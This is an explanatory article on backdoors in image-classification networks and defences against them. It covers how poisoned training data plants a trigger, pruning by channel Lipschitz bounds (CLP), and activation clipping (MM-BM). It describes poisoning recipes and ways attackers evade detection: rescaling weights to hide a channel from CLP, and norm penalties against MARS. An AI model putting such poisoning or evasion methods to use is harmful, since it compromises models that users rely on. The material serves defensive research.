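# Removing backdoors from neural networks by limiting internal activations

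## How a backdoor trigger outweighs the rest of the input

A backdoor is a learned behavior that makes a neural network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network acts normally. Most of the basic experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained traffic-sign detectors that misidentified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a small sticker on them. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

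The risk arises because many users pay someone else to train their networks, train on data from strangers, or download a finished model. A user who checks a backdoored model on ordinary test images will see nothing wrong, because those images don't contain the trigger.

### How poisoned training data creates a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 color photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dog, deer and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify any image as a truck on command. The attacker takes a few hundred training images from other classes, pastes the same 3-by-3 patch of colored noise at the same spot on each, relabels them "truck" and adds them to the training set. The patch is the trigger, and truck is the target class. The source class of a triggered image is its true class,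 so a dog with the patch has source class dog. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger.

In *MM-BD*, a paper on detecting backdoors in trained networks, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) ran this attack with 500 poisoned images, about 1% of the training set. The patch covered nine of each image's 1,024 pixels. On average, the resulting networks classified 99.92% of triggered test images as the target class. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 91.59%, compared with 91.64% for networks without a backdoor.

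Ordinary training on the poisoned pictures is enough to create the backdoor. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers it multiplies its inputs by) until its outputs match the labels. The poisoned pictures show dogs, ships or frogs, but every one is labelled "truck". They all contain the patch, so the easiest way to fit them is to treat the patch as strong evidence for "truck". Wang and colleagues add that the normal features of a class vary a great deal (a bird class contains several species, seen from many angles), while the patch is always the same. This makes the patch easy to learn from few examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues added 57 pictures of people in purple sunglasses to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 images, and the attack then worked more than 90% of the time.

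### One image on its way through the network

A test photograph of a dog with the trigger patch in one corner enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel.

The first step is convolution. A filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is a channel (several papers call it a neuron). Its values are high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. One filter may respond to edges and another to a patch of brown. In a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to detect only the trigger.

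Batch normalization usually comes next. During training, this layer records the mean and variance of each channel. In the finished network, it subtracts the stored mean, divides by the stored standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* that this operation is linear and can be merged with the convolution before it. A value far above the stored mean therefore stays far above the rest instead of being pulled back into the normal range.

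The number at this stage is the pre-activation. A nonlinear function then turns it into the activation. Most image networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The activations go into another convolution, and the cycle repeats. Later channels respond to features such as fur, ears or wheels, which are combinations of what earlier channels detected.

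The network's final step is to compute one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities without changing their order, so the network picks the class with the highest logit. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest other logit. If a clean dog picture gets 8 for dog, 3 for truck and less for everything else, the margin for dog is 5.

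### Measuring an attack and a repair

Three percentages describe how such a network behaves. Clean accuracy (ACC) is its accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. Pictures of real trucks are excluded because "truck" is the correct answer for them. Recovered accuracy (PACC) is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their true class.

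PACC matters when someone tries to repair the network, because a repair could lower the ASR by making the network call a triggered dog a frog, which thwarts the attacker but still gives the user a wrong answer. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) measured an ACC of 91.63%, an ASR of 99.41% and a PACC of 0.57% for undefended networks with the 3-by-3 patch. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside any one target class, so these networks would assign about 8,950 of them to the target class when triggered and classify about 50 correctly.

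### How large the shift has to be

When a trigger is added to an image of a dog, the dog's ears and fur are still there. The channels that respond to them can still do so, and they still raise the dog logit. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), which presents an early system for finding backdoors, describes the trigger as overriding the normal classification. In the paper's simplified picture, the backdoor adds a dimension to the space in which the network separates classes. An input with the trigger has a high value along that dimension and lands in the target class whatever its other features are.

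For a network to classify a picture of a dog as a truck, the trigger has to favor truck by more than the dog's features favor dog. It can raise the truck logit, lower the dog logit, or do both, since only the difference between the two matters. Wang and colleagues report signs of both in *MM-BD*. They searched for the input that maximized the deer logit in a network with a backdoor targeting "deer". The other classes' logits were well below those that the same search produced in a clean network, although the search was not designed to lower them.

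The same paper derives a minimum size for the shift in a simplified case. Suppose the network is linear, so that each logit is just a weighted sum of the pixels: gₛ(x) = wₛ·x for the source class and gₜ(x) = wₜ·x for the target class. Suppose also that after training the network classifies every training example, clean or poisoned, with a margin of at least τ. For a clean dog picture xₛ this means

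wₛ·xₛ − wₜ·xₛ ≥ τ.

The attacker adds a trigger v to the same picture and labels it "truck". The network has to fit that label too, so

wₜ·(xₛ + v) − wₛ·(xₛ + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two lines makes every term in xₛ cancel, which leaves

wₜ·v − wₛ·v ≥ 2τ.

With τ = 5, the clean dog image's target-minus-source score is −5 or lower, and the triggered copy's score must be +5 or higher. The trigger therefore has to raise the score by at least 10, with five points to cancel dog's lead and five more to put truck ahead by the required margin. If dog led by 12 in the clean image, the poisoned copy would need a shift of at least 17. In a linear model, adding v shifts every image's score by the same amount, so the trigger has to be strong enough for the poisoned image whose clean version has the largest dog lead.

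Real networks are not linear, but in any classifier that meets the margin condition, the trigger still shifts the score of a poisoned training image by at least 2τ, from at most −τ without the trigger to at least +τ with it. In a linear model, this shift depends only on the trigger, so it is the same for every image. In a deep network, it can vary between images, but an ASR near 100% on unseen images means that it is nearly always large enough to produce the attacker's target class.

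Wang and colleagues also expect the largest margin that any input can produce to be much larger for the target class than for other classes. The algebra alone does not establish this, because 2τ and τ are both lower limits and a clean truck picture might have a margin of 15. Their support comes from experiments. In one small demonstration, they trained networks on two-dimensional points from three classes, with 500 training points per class, and added either 10 or 100 poisoned points. The target class's largest margin was far above those of the other two classes, and it stood out more with 100 poisoned points than with 10.

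### One very large activation or many modest ones

The result shows that the total shift is large, but not where inside the network it comes from or whether any single activation is large.

At the last layer, each channel contributes the rise in its activation times the difference between its weights for truck and for dog. If that difference is 0.5 for every channel involved and activations on clean images run from 0 to 2, one channel could produce the whole required shift of 10 by rising from 0 to 20. That would be a magnitude outlier, an activation far outside the channel's range on clean inputs. A hundred channels could produce the same shift, and so the same decision, by each rising by 0.2 while staying within their usual range.

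One large rise and a hundred small ones are very different for a defender. An activation bound limits the value a channel can pass on and clips anything larger to that limit. A bound of 2 would cut the single channel's contribution from 10 to 1, and the dog class would again have the highest score. The same bound would not affect the hundred small rises.

ReLU permits the single huge activation because its output has no upper limit. Older nonlinear functions such as the sigmoid level off at 1, so a unit that uses one cannot output a value of 20, however strongly the trigger drives it. To cause a large shift, the trigger would then need to act through many units or very large weights after them.

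Gu and colleagues strengthened a backdoor by exploiting the lack of an upper limit on activations. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, then retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Multiplying the weights lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, which means the backdoor was more effective. It also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, which made the backdoor somewhat easier to notice. This result doesn't show that every backdoor needs larger activations.

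### The common attacks

Much depends on the trigger, and researchers have tried many kinds. Six of them recur in tests of defenses:

- The BadNets patch replaces a small block of pixels, as in the dog example.
- The blended attack mixes a pattern k into the image x at some ratio α, giving αk + (1 − α)x. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty picture and random noise; later tests on CIFAR-10 often blend in a 3-by-3 patch at a ratio of 0.2.
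- The clean-label attack puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. It also distorts those images so that their real features are harder to learn from.
- WaNet bends the whole image slightly, with no pasted pattern at all.
- The input-aware attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, and one image's trigger is not supposed to work on another.
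- The global chessboard pattern brightens every other pixel by 3 steps on the 255-step color scale, too little for a person to notice.

The 2τ argument does not fit the clean-label attack well. The attack's training set contains no triggered dogs labeled "truck", so nothing in training forces the trigger to outweigh a dog's features. The network can still learn this override, but in the *MM-BD* experiments the ASR was 11.27% at a poisoning rate of 0.4% and reached 94.13% only at 25%. Zheng and colleagues, with a different training setup, got close to 100% at a rate of 1%, so the weakness is not inherent in the method. Whenever the attack succeeds on a dog picture, the shift must at least exceed that picture's margin.

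Without a defense, the patch and the chessboard both work almost perfectly, with average ASRs of 99.41% and 99.26% in the 2023 measurements. But when Wang and colleagues recorded the highest activation in each channel, they found that the patch pushed many of them far above their clean values, while the chessboard raised them only slightly. The *MM-BD* paper hypothesizes that the chessboard is too faint to change any one channel much, so the network learns to rely on moderate changes in a relatively large number of channels.

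### What the defender has to work with

The defender receives a finished network and can read its weights and run it on any input, but does not have the training data or know whether an attack took place. The defender also has no clean network for the same task to compare it with, since otherwise they could use that one instead. At best, they have a clean set, which is a small collection of trusted examples without the trigger. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the defenses that needed clean data had 500 images. Some defenses use none.

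The defender's main difficulty is not knowing the trigger. With it, finding the affected channels would be easy. Zheng and colleagues did so for research by running the same test images through a network with and without the trigger patch and averaging the change in each channel, but they note that a defender generally cannot do this. Defenses therefore rely on signs that are visible without the trigger. Some prune channels whose weights allow a high Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in output to change in input), some set upper limits on activations, and some compare the distribution of a network's activations with the distribution that clean data produce.

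## Pruning the channels most sensitive to their input

Zheng and colleagues introduced Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) in 2022. It removes the channels whose weights would let a small change in the image cause an unusually large change in their values. CLP requires only the network's weights, so the defender doesn't need clean data or a guess about the trigger.

The idea comes from the fact that a small trigger has a large effect. A trigger v has to raise the target-minus-source score of a poisoned training image by at least 2τ. If ‖v‖ is the length of the change it makes to the image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the score has to rise by at least 2τ/‖v‖ per unit of change. When color values run from 0 to 1, a 3-by-3 patch alters 27 numbers, so its length is at most √27, or about 5.2. With τ = 5, the score then has to rise by at least 10/5.2, or about 1.9,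 per unit. The chessboard pattern has a length of only about 0.46, so the score has to rise by at least about 22 per unit.

High sensitivity somewhere in a network doesn't prove that the network has a backdoor. Ordinary networks are also very sensitive to certain changes in their input, which is why adversarial attacks can fool them with alterations too faint to see. Zheng and colleagues therefore looked at each channel separately, expecting those that detect the trigger to be more sensitive than the rest.

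### A bound on one channel's sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 5, moving the input by a distance of 1 can never move the output by more than 5. Zheng and colleagues treat the path from the image to a single channel as a function of its own and call its constant the channel Lipschitz constant.

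Computing this constant exactly is impractical in a deep network, but going through the network one layer at a time gives an upper bound. The linear part of a layer computes Wz + b from its input z, so changing the input by d changes the output by Wd. Its constant is the largest ratio of ‖Wd‖ to ‖d‖, which is the spectral norm of W, written σ(W). ReLU has a constant of 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. When one layer feeds another, the product of their constants is an upper bound for the two together. For example, if one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, together they can increase it at most sixfold.

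The value of channel k in layer l depends on only one row of that layer's matrix, wₖ. The most that a single row can multiply a change by is its own length, ‖wₖ‖. This gives the bound:

channel Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖wₖ‖ × σ(Wₗ₋₁) × … × σ(W₂) × σ(W₁).

The derivation assumes that the layers form a simple chain. ResNet-18, the network in most of the experiments, also has shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so the product isn't exactly right for this network. This doesn't affect which channels CLP removes.

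### Reducing the bound to one number per channel

All the channels in a layer receive the same input, so they also share the factors for the earlier layers. Call the product of those factors C. The bound for channel k is then C‖wₖ‖. If the norms ‖wₖ‖ in the layer have mean M and standard deviation S, the bounds have mean CM and standard deviation CS. CLP looks for channels that satisfy

C‖wₖ‖ > CM + uCS,

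where u is a number that the defender chooses. Dividing by C leaves

‖wₖ‖ > M + uS.

CLP therefore doesn't need to compute C. Shortcuts change the value of C, but it is still the same for every channel in the layer.

Batch normalization does affect the comparison, because it rescales each channel by a different amount. It turns the convolution's output wₖ·z into

γₖ(wₖ·z − mₖ)/sₖ + βₖ,

where mₖ and sₖ are the stored mean and standard deviation and γₖ and βₖ are the learned scale and offset. A change in z passes through this expression multiplied by γₖ/sₖ, and the other terms cancel. CLP treats the convolution and the normalization as one linear layer with weights (γₖ/sₖ)wₖ. Suppose that two channels have a learned scale of 1. One has a filter with norm 0.5 and a stored standard deviation of 0.1, and the other has a filter with norm 2 and a stored standard deviation of 2. Their combined norms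 are 5 and 1. The channel with the smaller filter is five times as sensitive as the other one.

As a last simplification, Zheng and colleagues arrange each filter's weights in a small matrix and take its spectral norm, which is much faster than using the matrix for the full convolution. In a layer with 64 input channels, a 3-by-3 filter has 64 × 9 = 576 weights, which they arrange in a 64-by-9 matrix. The full matrix is far larger because the network applies the filter at every position in the image. For a 32-by-32 map, the full matrix for one output channel has 1,024 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 67 million entries, nearly all of them zero.

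The spectral norm of the small matrix approximates the norm of the full convolution. For a 3-by-3 filter, the true value is between one and three times as large, depending on how much the responses at neighboring positions add up. Two channels with the same score can therefore differ in real sensitivity by up to a factor of three. Zheng and colleagues justify the approximation by its results.

### The pruning rule

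For each layer, CLP computes the norm of every channel, finds the mean and standard deviation of those norms, and marks the channels whose norms are more than u standard deviations above the mean. After processing all the layers, it sets the filter weights of the marked channels to zero. These channels then have the same value for every image, so they carry no information about the trigger. CLP requires no further training.

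Suppose a layer has 64 channels and u = 3. The norms of 63 channels have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while one channel that detects the trigger has a norm of 2.0. This outlier raises the layer's mean to 1.016 and its standard deviation to 0.159. The threshold is 1.016 + 3 × 0.159, or about 1.49, so CLP prunes the channel with norm 2.0. It would prune another channel only if its norm were almost five standard deviations above the average of the 63.

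Suppose instead that the backdoor uses 16 of the 64 channels. Those 16 have an average norm of 1.3, the other 48 have an average of 1.0, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.1. The mean for the layer is 1.075 and the standard deviation is 0.164, which puts the threshold at about 1.57. One of the 16 would have to be 2.7 within-group standard deviations above their average to cross it, so CLP will probably prune none of them. Their combined excess norm is 4.8, compared with 1.0 for the single channel in the previous example, but it is spread over more channels and also raises the threshold.

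A lower u would help in this layer. At u = 0.5 the threshold is about 1.16, which lies between the two groups, and CLP would prune most of the 16. But the same u applies to every layer. In a layer with no raised channels and norms that follow a bell curve, u = 0.5 would remove about 31% of the channels.

The rule also can't remove more than a certain fraction of the channels, because in any set of numbers at most 1/(1 + u²) of them can be more than u standard deviations above the mean. With u = 3 this is 10%, or 6 channels out of 64, and with u = 5 it is 2 out of 64. If an attacker spreads a backdoor over 16 of the 64 channels, CLP at u = 3 can't remove all of them, however high their norms are.

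The rule doesn't test whether a network has a backdoor, and it will usually prune at least one channel from a clean network. ResNet-18 has 4,800 channels in its convolutional layers. If the norms in each layer were normally distributed, about six or seven channels would be above the threshold at u = 3 by chance.

### How closely the bound follows the trigger's effect

To check whether high-norm channels are really the ones that respond to a trigger, Zheng and colleagues used the average change that the trigger causes in each channel, which they call the trigger-activated change (TAC). If δ(x) is the test image x with the trigger added, the TAC of channel k is the average over all test images of

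‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(δ(x))‖,

where Fₖ(x) is the channel's map of pre-activations. A channel with a single position that goes from 1.5 to 6.5 has a change of 5. So does a channel that goes from 6.5 to 1.5, which means that TAC also picks out channels that the trigger suppresses.

Zheng and colleagues measured TAC in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, using CIFAR-10 images and one target class, and plotted it against the bound for each of 20 layers. In some layers, a few channels had a much higher TAC than the others, and most of those channels also had an unusually high bound. They describe the correlation as strong but don't give a coefficient. The plot covers only this combination of attack, network and dataset, which is probably a favorable case for CLP because Wang and colleagues found that a BadNets patch pushes many channels far above their clean values.

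Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, repeated the comparison for the last four convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. They also found a positive correlation when they trained the whole network on BadNets data. The correlation did not hold when an attack called DRUPE put a backdoor into a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns images into features for other people's classifiers. The channels that responded to the trigger were more dispersed in that encoder, and CLP did not repair such networks well.

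Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) prove in *MARS* that a channel's TAC can't exceed its Lipschitz bound multiplied by the average length of the trigger's change to the image. This follows almost directly from the definition of a Lipschitz constant, which covers every pair of inputs, including a clean image and its triggered copy. A low enough bound therefore rules out a large TAC, but a high bound only means that some change to the image might have a large effect, and the trigger may not be that change.

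For example, a filter with weights 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. If its two inputs change by 0.6 and 0.8, a change of length 1, its output rises by 5. If they change by 0.8 and −0.6, also a change of length 1, its output stays the same. Another filter with weights 1.6 and −1.2 has a norm of only 2, but its output rises by 2 in response to this second change. If the second change comes from the trigger, only the filter with norm 2 responds to it, yet CLP would prune the filter with norm 5 first.

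The guarantee is also weak in deep layers. If ten earlier layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product of their norms is 1,024, so even a channel with a small norm has a bound too high to rule out more than very little. In practice, CLP depends on the observed tendency of ordinary training to give trigger-detecting filters large weights.

An attacker who can edit the network could break that connection without changing the network's behavior. For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z). The attacker can therefore divide a channel's combined weights and offset by 20 and multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by 20. The network will give the same output for every image, but the channel's norm is now a twentieth of what it was and CLP may no longer mark it. The norms of the filters in the next layer will rise, and if many of them use the channel, the threshold there will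 rise too. (Gu and colleagues did something close to the opposite when they multiplied the weights leading into their trigger-detecting neurons by 20, which would have made those neurons easier for CLP to find.)

This rescaling would not hide the channel from a defender who compares its activation with its range on clean inputs, because both shrink by the same factor. A high norm therefore differs from a magnitude outlier, since CLP compares a channel's weights with those of its neighbors, while a magnitude outlier is an activation that is unusual for that channel.

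### Results without any data

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which is harder and has 200 classes. They used a default poisoning rate of 10%, with u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. Besides the attacks described earlier, they tested CLP against three others. In the all-to-all version of BadNets, the trigger makes the network assign each image to the class after its true one, so there is no single target class. In the Trojan attack, the attacker designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons and then retrains the network. The sample-specific attack generates a separate trigger for each image, and they ran it only on Tiny ImageNet because it needs larger images.

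The table gives their results in percent, before and after CLP.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 ACC | CIFAR-10 ASR | Tiny ImageNet ACC | Tiny ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.86 → 93.46 | 100.00 → 1.38 | 62.99 → 62.94 | 99.89 → 0.61 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 → 93.69 | 93.89 → 1.06 | – | – |
| Trojan | 94.06 → 93.54 | 100.00 → 2.06 | 64.09 → 63.86 | 99.99 → 0.77 |
| Clean-label | 93.14 → 91.89 | 100.00 → 2.84 | 64.94 → 64.71 | 84.74 → 0.41 |
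| Blended | 94.17 → 94.07 | 99.62 → 1.90 | 63.30 → 63.12 | 99.70 → 0.74 |
| Input-aware | 93.87 → 92.78 | 97.91 → 9.88 | 61.40 → 59.09 | 98.28 → 8.70 |
| WaNet | 94.50 → 94.06 | 99.67 → 0.56 | 60.76 → 59.52 | 99.92 → 1.57 |
| Sample-specific | – | – | 66.51 → 63.49 | 99.78 → 0.42 |
| Average | 94.03 → 93.36 | 98.72 → 2.81 | 63.43 → 62.39 | 97.47 → 1.89 |

These are large reductions for a method that uses no data, and clean accuracy falls by only about one percentage point or less on average. An ASR of exactly zero is unrealistic because any network sometimes misclassifies inputs from other classes as the target class. On CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of about 93% and errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, ordinary mistakes alone would produce an ASR of about 0.7%. Most of the ASRs that remain after pruning are within about two points of that.

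CLP works less well against the input-aware attack than against the others. An ASR of 9.88% on CIFAR-10 means that the network still assigns about 890 of the 9,000 triggered images to the target class. The 8.70% on Tiny ImageNet is even further above the level that ordinary mistakes would explain, because errors there can fall into any of 199 wrong classes. Without this attack, the average ASR after CLP would be 1.63% on CIFAR-10 and 0.75% on Tiny ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

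They also don't report recovered accuracy (PACC), so the repaired networks might still be putting some triggered images in other wrong classes.

CLP does better on average than the other defenses, although they had 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the clean images, left an average ASR of 36.07% on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning, which first removes channels that are inactive on clean images, left 39.29%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes the channels where small disturbances most harm the network's output, left 18.23%. Other defenses sometimes beat CLP on individual attacks. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR of the clean-label attack to 0.39% on CIFAR-10, and fine-pruning reduced that of the input-aware attack to 0.21% on Tiny ImageNet, though with a lower clean accuracy than CLP (57.03% against 59.09%).

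CLP is also fast. It took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the other methods took between 12.35 and 25.68 seconds on a graphics card.

Some of the comparison figures are unreliable. On CIFAR-10, ANP and another defense, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), have the same clean accuracy and the same ASR for each of three attacks: BadNets with one target, input-aware and WaNet. Two different methods are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal on all six figures, so someone probably copied values from one column to the other. The preprint and the version Zheng and colleagues published at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) contain the same tables with the same apparent errors.

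The printed averages for NAD are also wrong. Its ASRs average 3.67% on CIFAR-10, not 4.30%, and 45.57% on Tiny ImageNet, not 62.13%. CLP's averages match its individual results. For the four CIFAR-10 attacks where the ANP and NAD columns differ, the average ASR is 1.97% for CLP, 2.29% for NAD and 27.78% for ANP. CLP's ASR is therefore only slightly lower than NAD's on CIFAR-10 but far lower on Tiny ImageNet, and CLP has the further advantage of not needing data.

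### Choosing the threshold

CLP's single setting, u, trades ACC against a lower ASR, because a lower u removes more channels. Zheng and colleagues varied u from 10 down to 0 and measured both at each step. For the attacks on ResNet-18, the ASR fell to nearly zero before the ACC began to drop. They use the gap between these two values of u to measure how safely a defender can choose the setting. Against the blended attack, any value from 3 to 5 works about equally well. When u is close to zero, CLP removes almost every channel with an above-average norm. The damaged network can then assign every input to one class, and for some attacks the ASR rises again to 100%.

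The safe range is narrowest for the clean-label attack. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the bounds in these networks stand out less than with other attacks. This may be because clean-label training puts less pressure on the trigger to outweigh a dog's features, so the filters that detect the trigger may not need such large weights. Setting u = 3 still reduced the ASR to 2.84%, but clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points, the largest drop among the seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

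The poisoning rate also matters for this attack, but another error in the tables obscures its effect. The labels for 1% and 10% are almost certainly reversed, in both the preprint and the ECCV version. According to the text, CLP does worst on the clean-label attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, with an ASR of about 10%, but the table lists 10.04% under a rate of 10% and 2.84% under 1%. The 1% rows also repeat most of the figures from the main results, where the stated rate was 10%.

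With the labels corrected, the ASR of the clean-label attack after CLP rises from 2.84% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 5.96% at 5% and 10.04% at 1%. For the four other attacks in the table, the ASR stays between 0.74% and 6.42% and shows no consistent trend. The increase for the clean-label attack is more of a problem than Zheng and colleagues suggest when they say the poisoning rate has little effect, because an attacker who wants to avoid notice will prefer to poison fewer images.

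The best value of u also depends on the network's architecture. Zheng and colleagues tested BadNets on six networks from the ResNet, VGG and SENet families. The best u for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for the others. They recommend a value between 3 and 4 as a general choice. The ResNet networks, which they used for their main results, were less tolerant of a poor choice than the other two families.

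At u = 9, at most one channel in 82 in a layer can be above the threshold, so CLP can't prune anything in VGG-16's two 64-channel layers. Over the whole network, it can remove at most 47 of the 4,224 convolutional channels. If that is enough to disable the backdoor, the backdoor must have depended on very few channels with extreme norms, as in the 64-channel example with a single outlier. The VGG-16 result doesn't show that this is true of other attacks or architectures.

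A defender who uses CLP in practice can't plot the ASR curve, because that requires triggered images. Without any data, the defender can't plot the accuracy curve either and must use a default value of u. BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defenses, lets researchers set u directly or give a minimum and maximum for it. With a clean set, a defender could lower u until accuracy begins to fall. This should work when the backdoor disappears at a much higher u than the one at which accuracy starts to fall, but it gives up the advantage of needing no data.

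### Later uses of the channel bound

Researchers have since looked for better ways to estimate which channels respond to a trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) treats TAC as an oracle metric, one that would identify the right channels but requires information the defender lacks. It describes CLP as using large weights in place of a large TAC, and proposes to reconstruct the trigger-activated changes themselves. Others have applied CLP to new kinds of network. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses it as a comparison method on the adapter of a vision-language model, a module the attacker has trained to contain the backdoor.

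Wan and colleagues use the bound in federated learning, where many clients train copies of a network on their own data and a central server averages the copies. Some clients may be attackers who send backdoored copies. The simplest way to apply CLP is to prune every copy before averaging. In their tests, this reduced the ASR of the 3DFed attack, which defeated most of the older defenses they tried. But it also left accuracy 1.64 to 15.82 points lower than their own method did, depending on the dataset.

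Their method, MARS, uses the norms to compare whole networks and doesn't prune any channels. For each copy, it collects the highest 5% of the norms in every layer. It then divides the copies into two groups by the similarity of these sets of norms, and discards the group with the higher norms if the two groups are far enough apart. In one series of tests, MARS identified every backdoored copy as the attackers' share of the clients rose from 10% to 95%, and rejected no clean copies. This is an easier problem than the one CLP is meant to solve, because the server can compare many networks trained for the same task. Someone who downloads a single model can only compare each channel with the others in its layer.

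Wan and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defense. These attackers train their copies with an added penalty on the channels' norms to keep them low. With a penalty weight of 0.01 or less, MARS still found all the backdoored copies. At 0.05 and above, the backdoored copies had lower norms than the clean ones, and MARS kept the backdoored copies.

When MARS kept the wrong group, the averaged network assigned every image to the target class, with or without the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, and its ASR was 100%. The penalty had kept the norms low, but any user would notice after a few test images that the classifier was broken, so this result doesn't show that a backdoor can work without high norms. Wan and colleagues didn't report results for penalties between 0.01 and 0.05, where an attacker might be able to lower the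 norms and still have a network that behaves normally without the trigger.

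## Setting upper limits on internal activations

Activation clipping puts an upper limit on each channel's activation and leaves all the weights as they are. CLP disables a channel completely if its weights are unusually sensitive, whereas clipping lets the channel go on working and changes only the values above the limit. If a is the activation and z is the channel's bound, the network passes on the smaller of the two:

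min(a, z).

A bound of 0 would make a ReLU channel output zero for every image, which is the same as pruning it.

Wang and colleagues use the same upper bound at every position in a channel, because a filter should produce the same range of values wherever it is applied. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *MM-BD*, they clipped only the 1st, 5th and 9th convolutional layers of ResNet-18. These layers have 256 channels in total, so the repair adds 256 numbers to a network with about 11 million weights.

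Limiting activations is different from limiting weights, because many modest weights can add up to a large activation. For example, a filter with 576 inputs of 1 and 576 weights of 0.1 has an output of 57.6. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a paper on backdoors designed to be undetectable, includes weight clipping among the defenses it tests. The limits range from 10% to 100% of the network's largest weight, and the reported result uses the strictest limit that keeps clean accuracy within 5% of its original value.

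### When a bound restores the correct class

Suppose a network computes its dog score by adding three channels, for ears, fur and snout, and its truck score by adding a different set of channels. A picture of a dog gives each dog channel an activation of 2, so the dog score is 6. The trigger raises one truck channel to 10, so the truck score is 10 and the network classifies the picture as a truck.

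With a bound of 3 on every channel, the truck score falls to 3 while the dog score stays at 6, so the network gives the right answer again. Any bound below 6 works here, and even a bound of 1, which also lowers the dog channels' activations, leaves dog ahead by 3 to 1.

Now suppose that the trigger raises five truck channels to 2.5 each. The truck score is 12.5, which is higher than before, but a bound of 3 changes nothing. Lowering the bound for all channels doesn't help either. With a bound of 2, truck leads by 10 to 6, and with a bound of 1 it leads by 5 to 3.

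Separate bounds for each channel might still work. If the five truck channels never go above 1 on clean images, the defender can set their bounds to 1 and leave the dog channels unchanged, which makes the scores 5 for truck and 6 for dog. But if clean images of trucks also raise those channels to 2.5, any bound low enough to stop the trigger will also lower the truck score on those images. The right bound therefore depends on each channel's normal range, which the defender needs a set of clean images to measure.

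### MM-BM: making the bounds as small as possible

Wang and colleagues introduced Maximum-Margin-based Backdoor Mitigation (MM-BM) in *MM-BD*. MM-BM searches for the smallest upper limits on activations that still let the network classify at least 95% of the clean set correctly. The method was the runner-up in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition.

Write gₖ(x) for the original logit of class k on image x, ḡₖ(x) for the same logit after clipping, and Z for all the bounds together. For N clean images and K classes, the logit error is

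E(Z) = (1/NK) Σₓ Σₖ [ḡₖ(x) − gₖ(x)]².

MM-BM minimizes

E(Z) + λ Σₗ ‖zₗ‖,

where zₗ is the list of bounds in layer l, ‖zₗ‖ is its length, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The logit error keeps the network's behavior on clean images close to the original. Preserving these logits makes sense only if the backdoor has little effect on them when the trigger is absent, which Wang and colleagues assume. Comparing logits also provides more information from a small clean set than comparing labels, because each CIFAR-10 image supplies ten numbers to match. It also avoids pushing the network to become even more confident in the correct class, as training on the labels would.

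All the bounds start at a high value, such as 100, where they have no effect, and the penalty then lowers them. While a bound is above every clean activation in its channel, lowering it doesn't change the logits on clean images, so the penalty keeps lowering it. Once the bound falls below the highest clean activation, the logit error begins to rise. Suppose that the fur channel goes up to 2 on clean images and feeds the dog logit with a weight of 1. Lowering its bound from 100 to 2 doesn't change the dog logit on clean images, but lowering it to 1.5 reduces that logit by 0.5 on the images that reach 2. If clean images never activate a channel, its bound can fall almost to zero.

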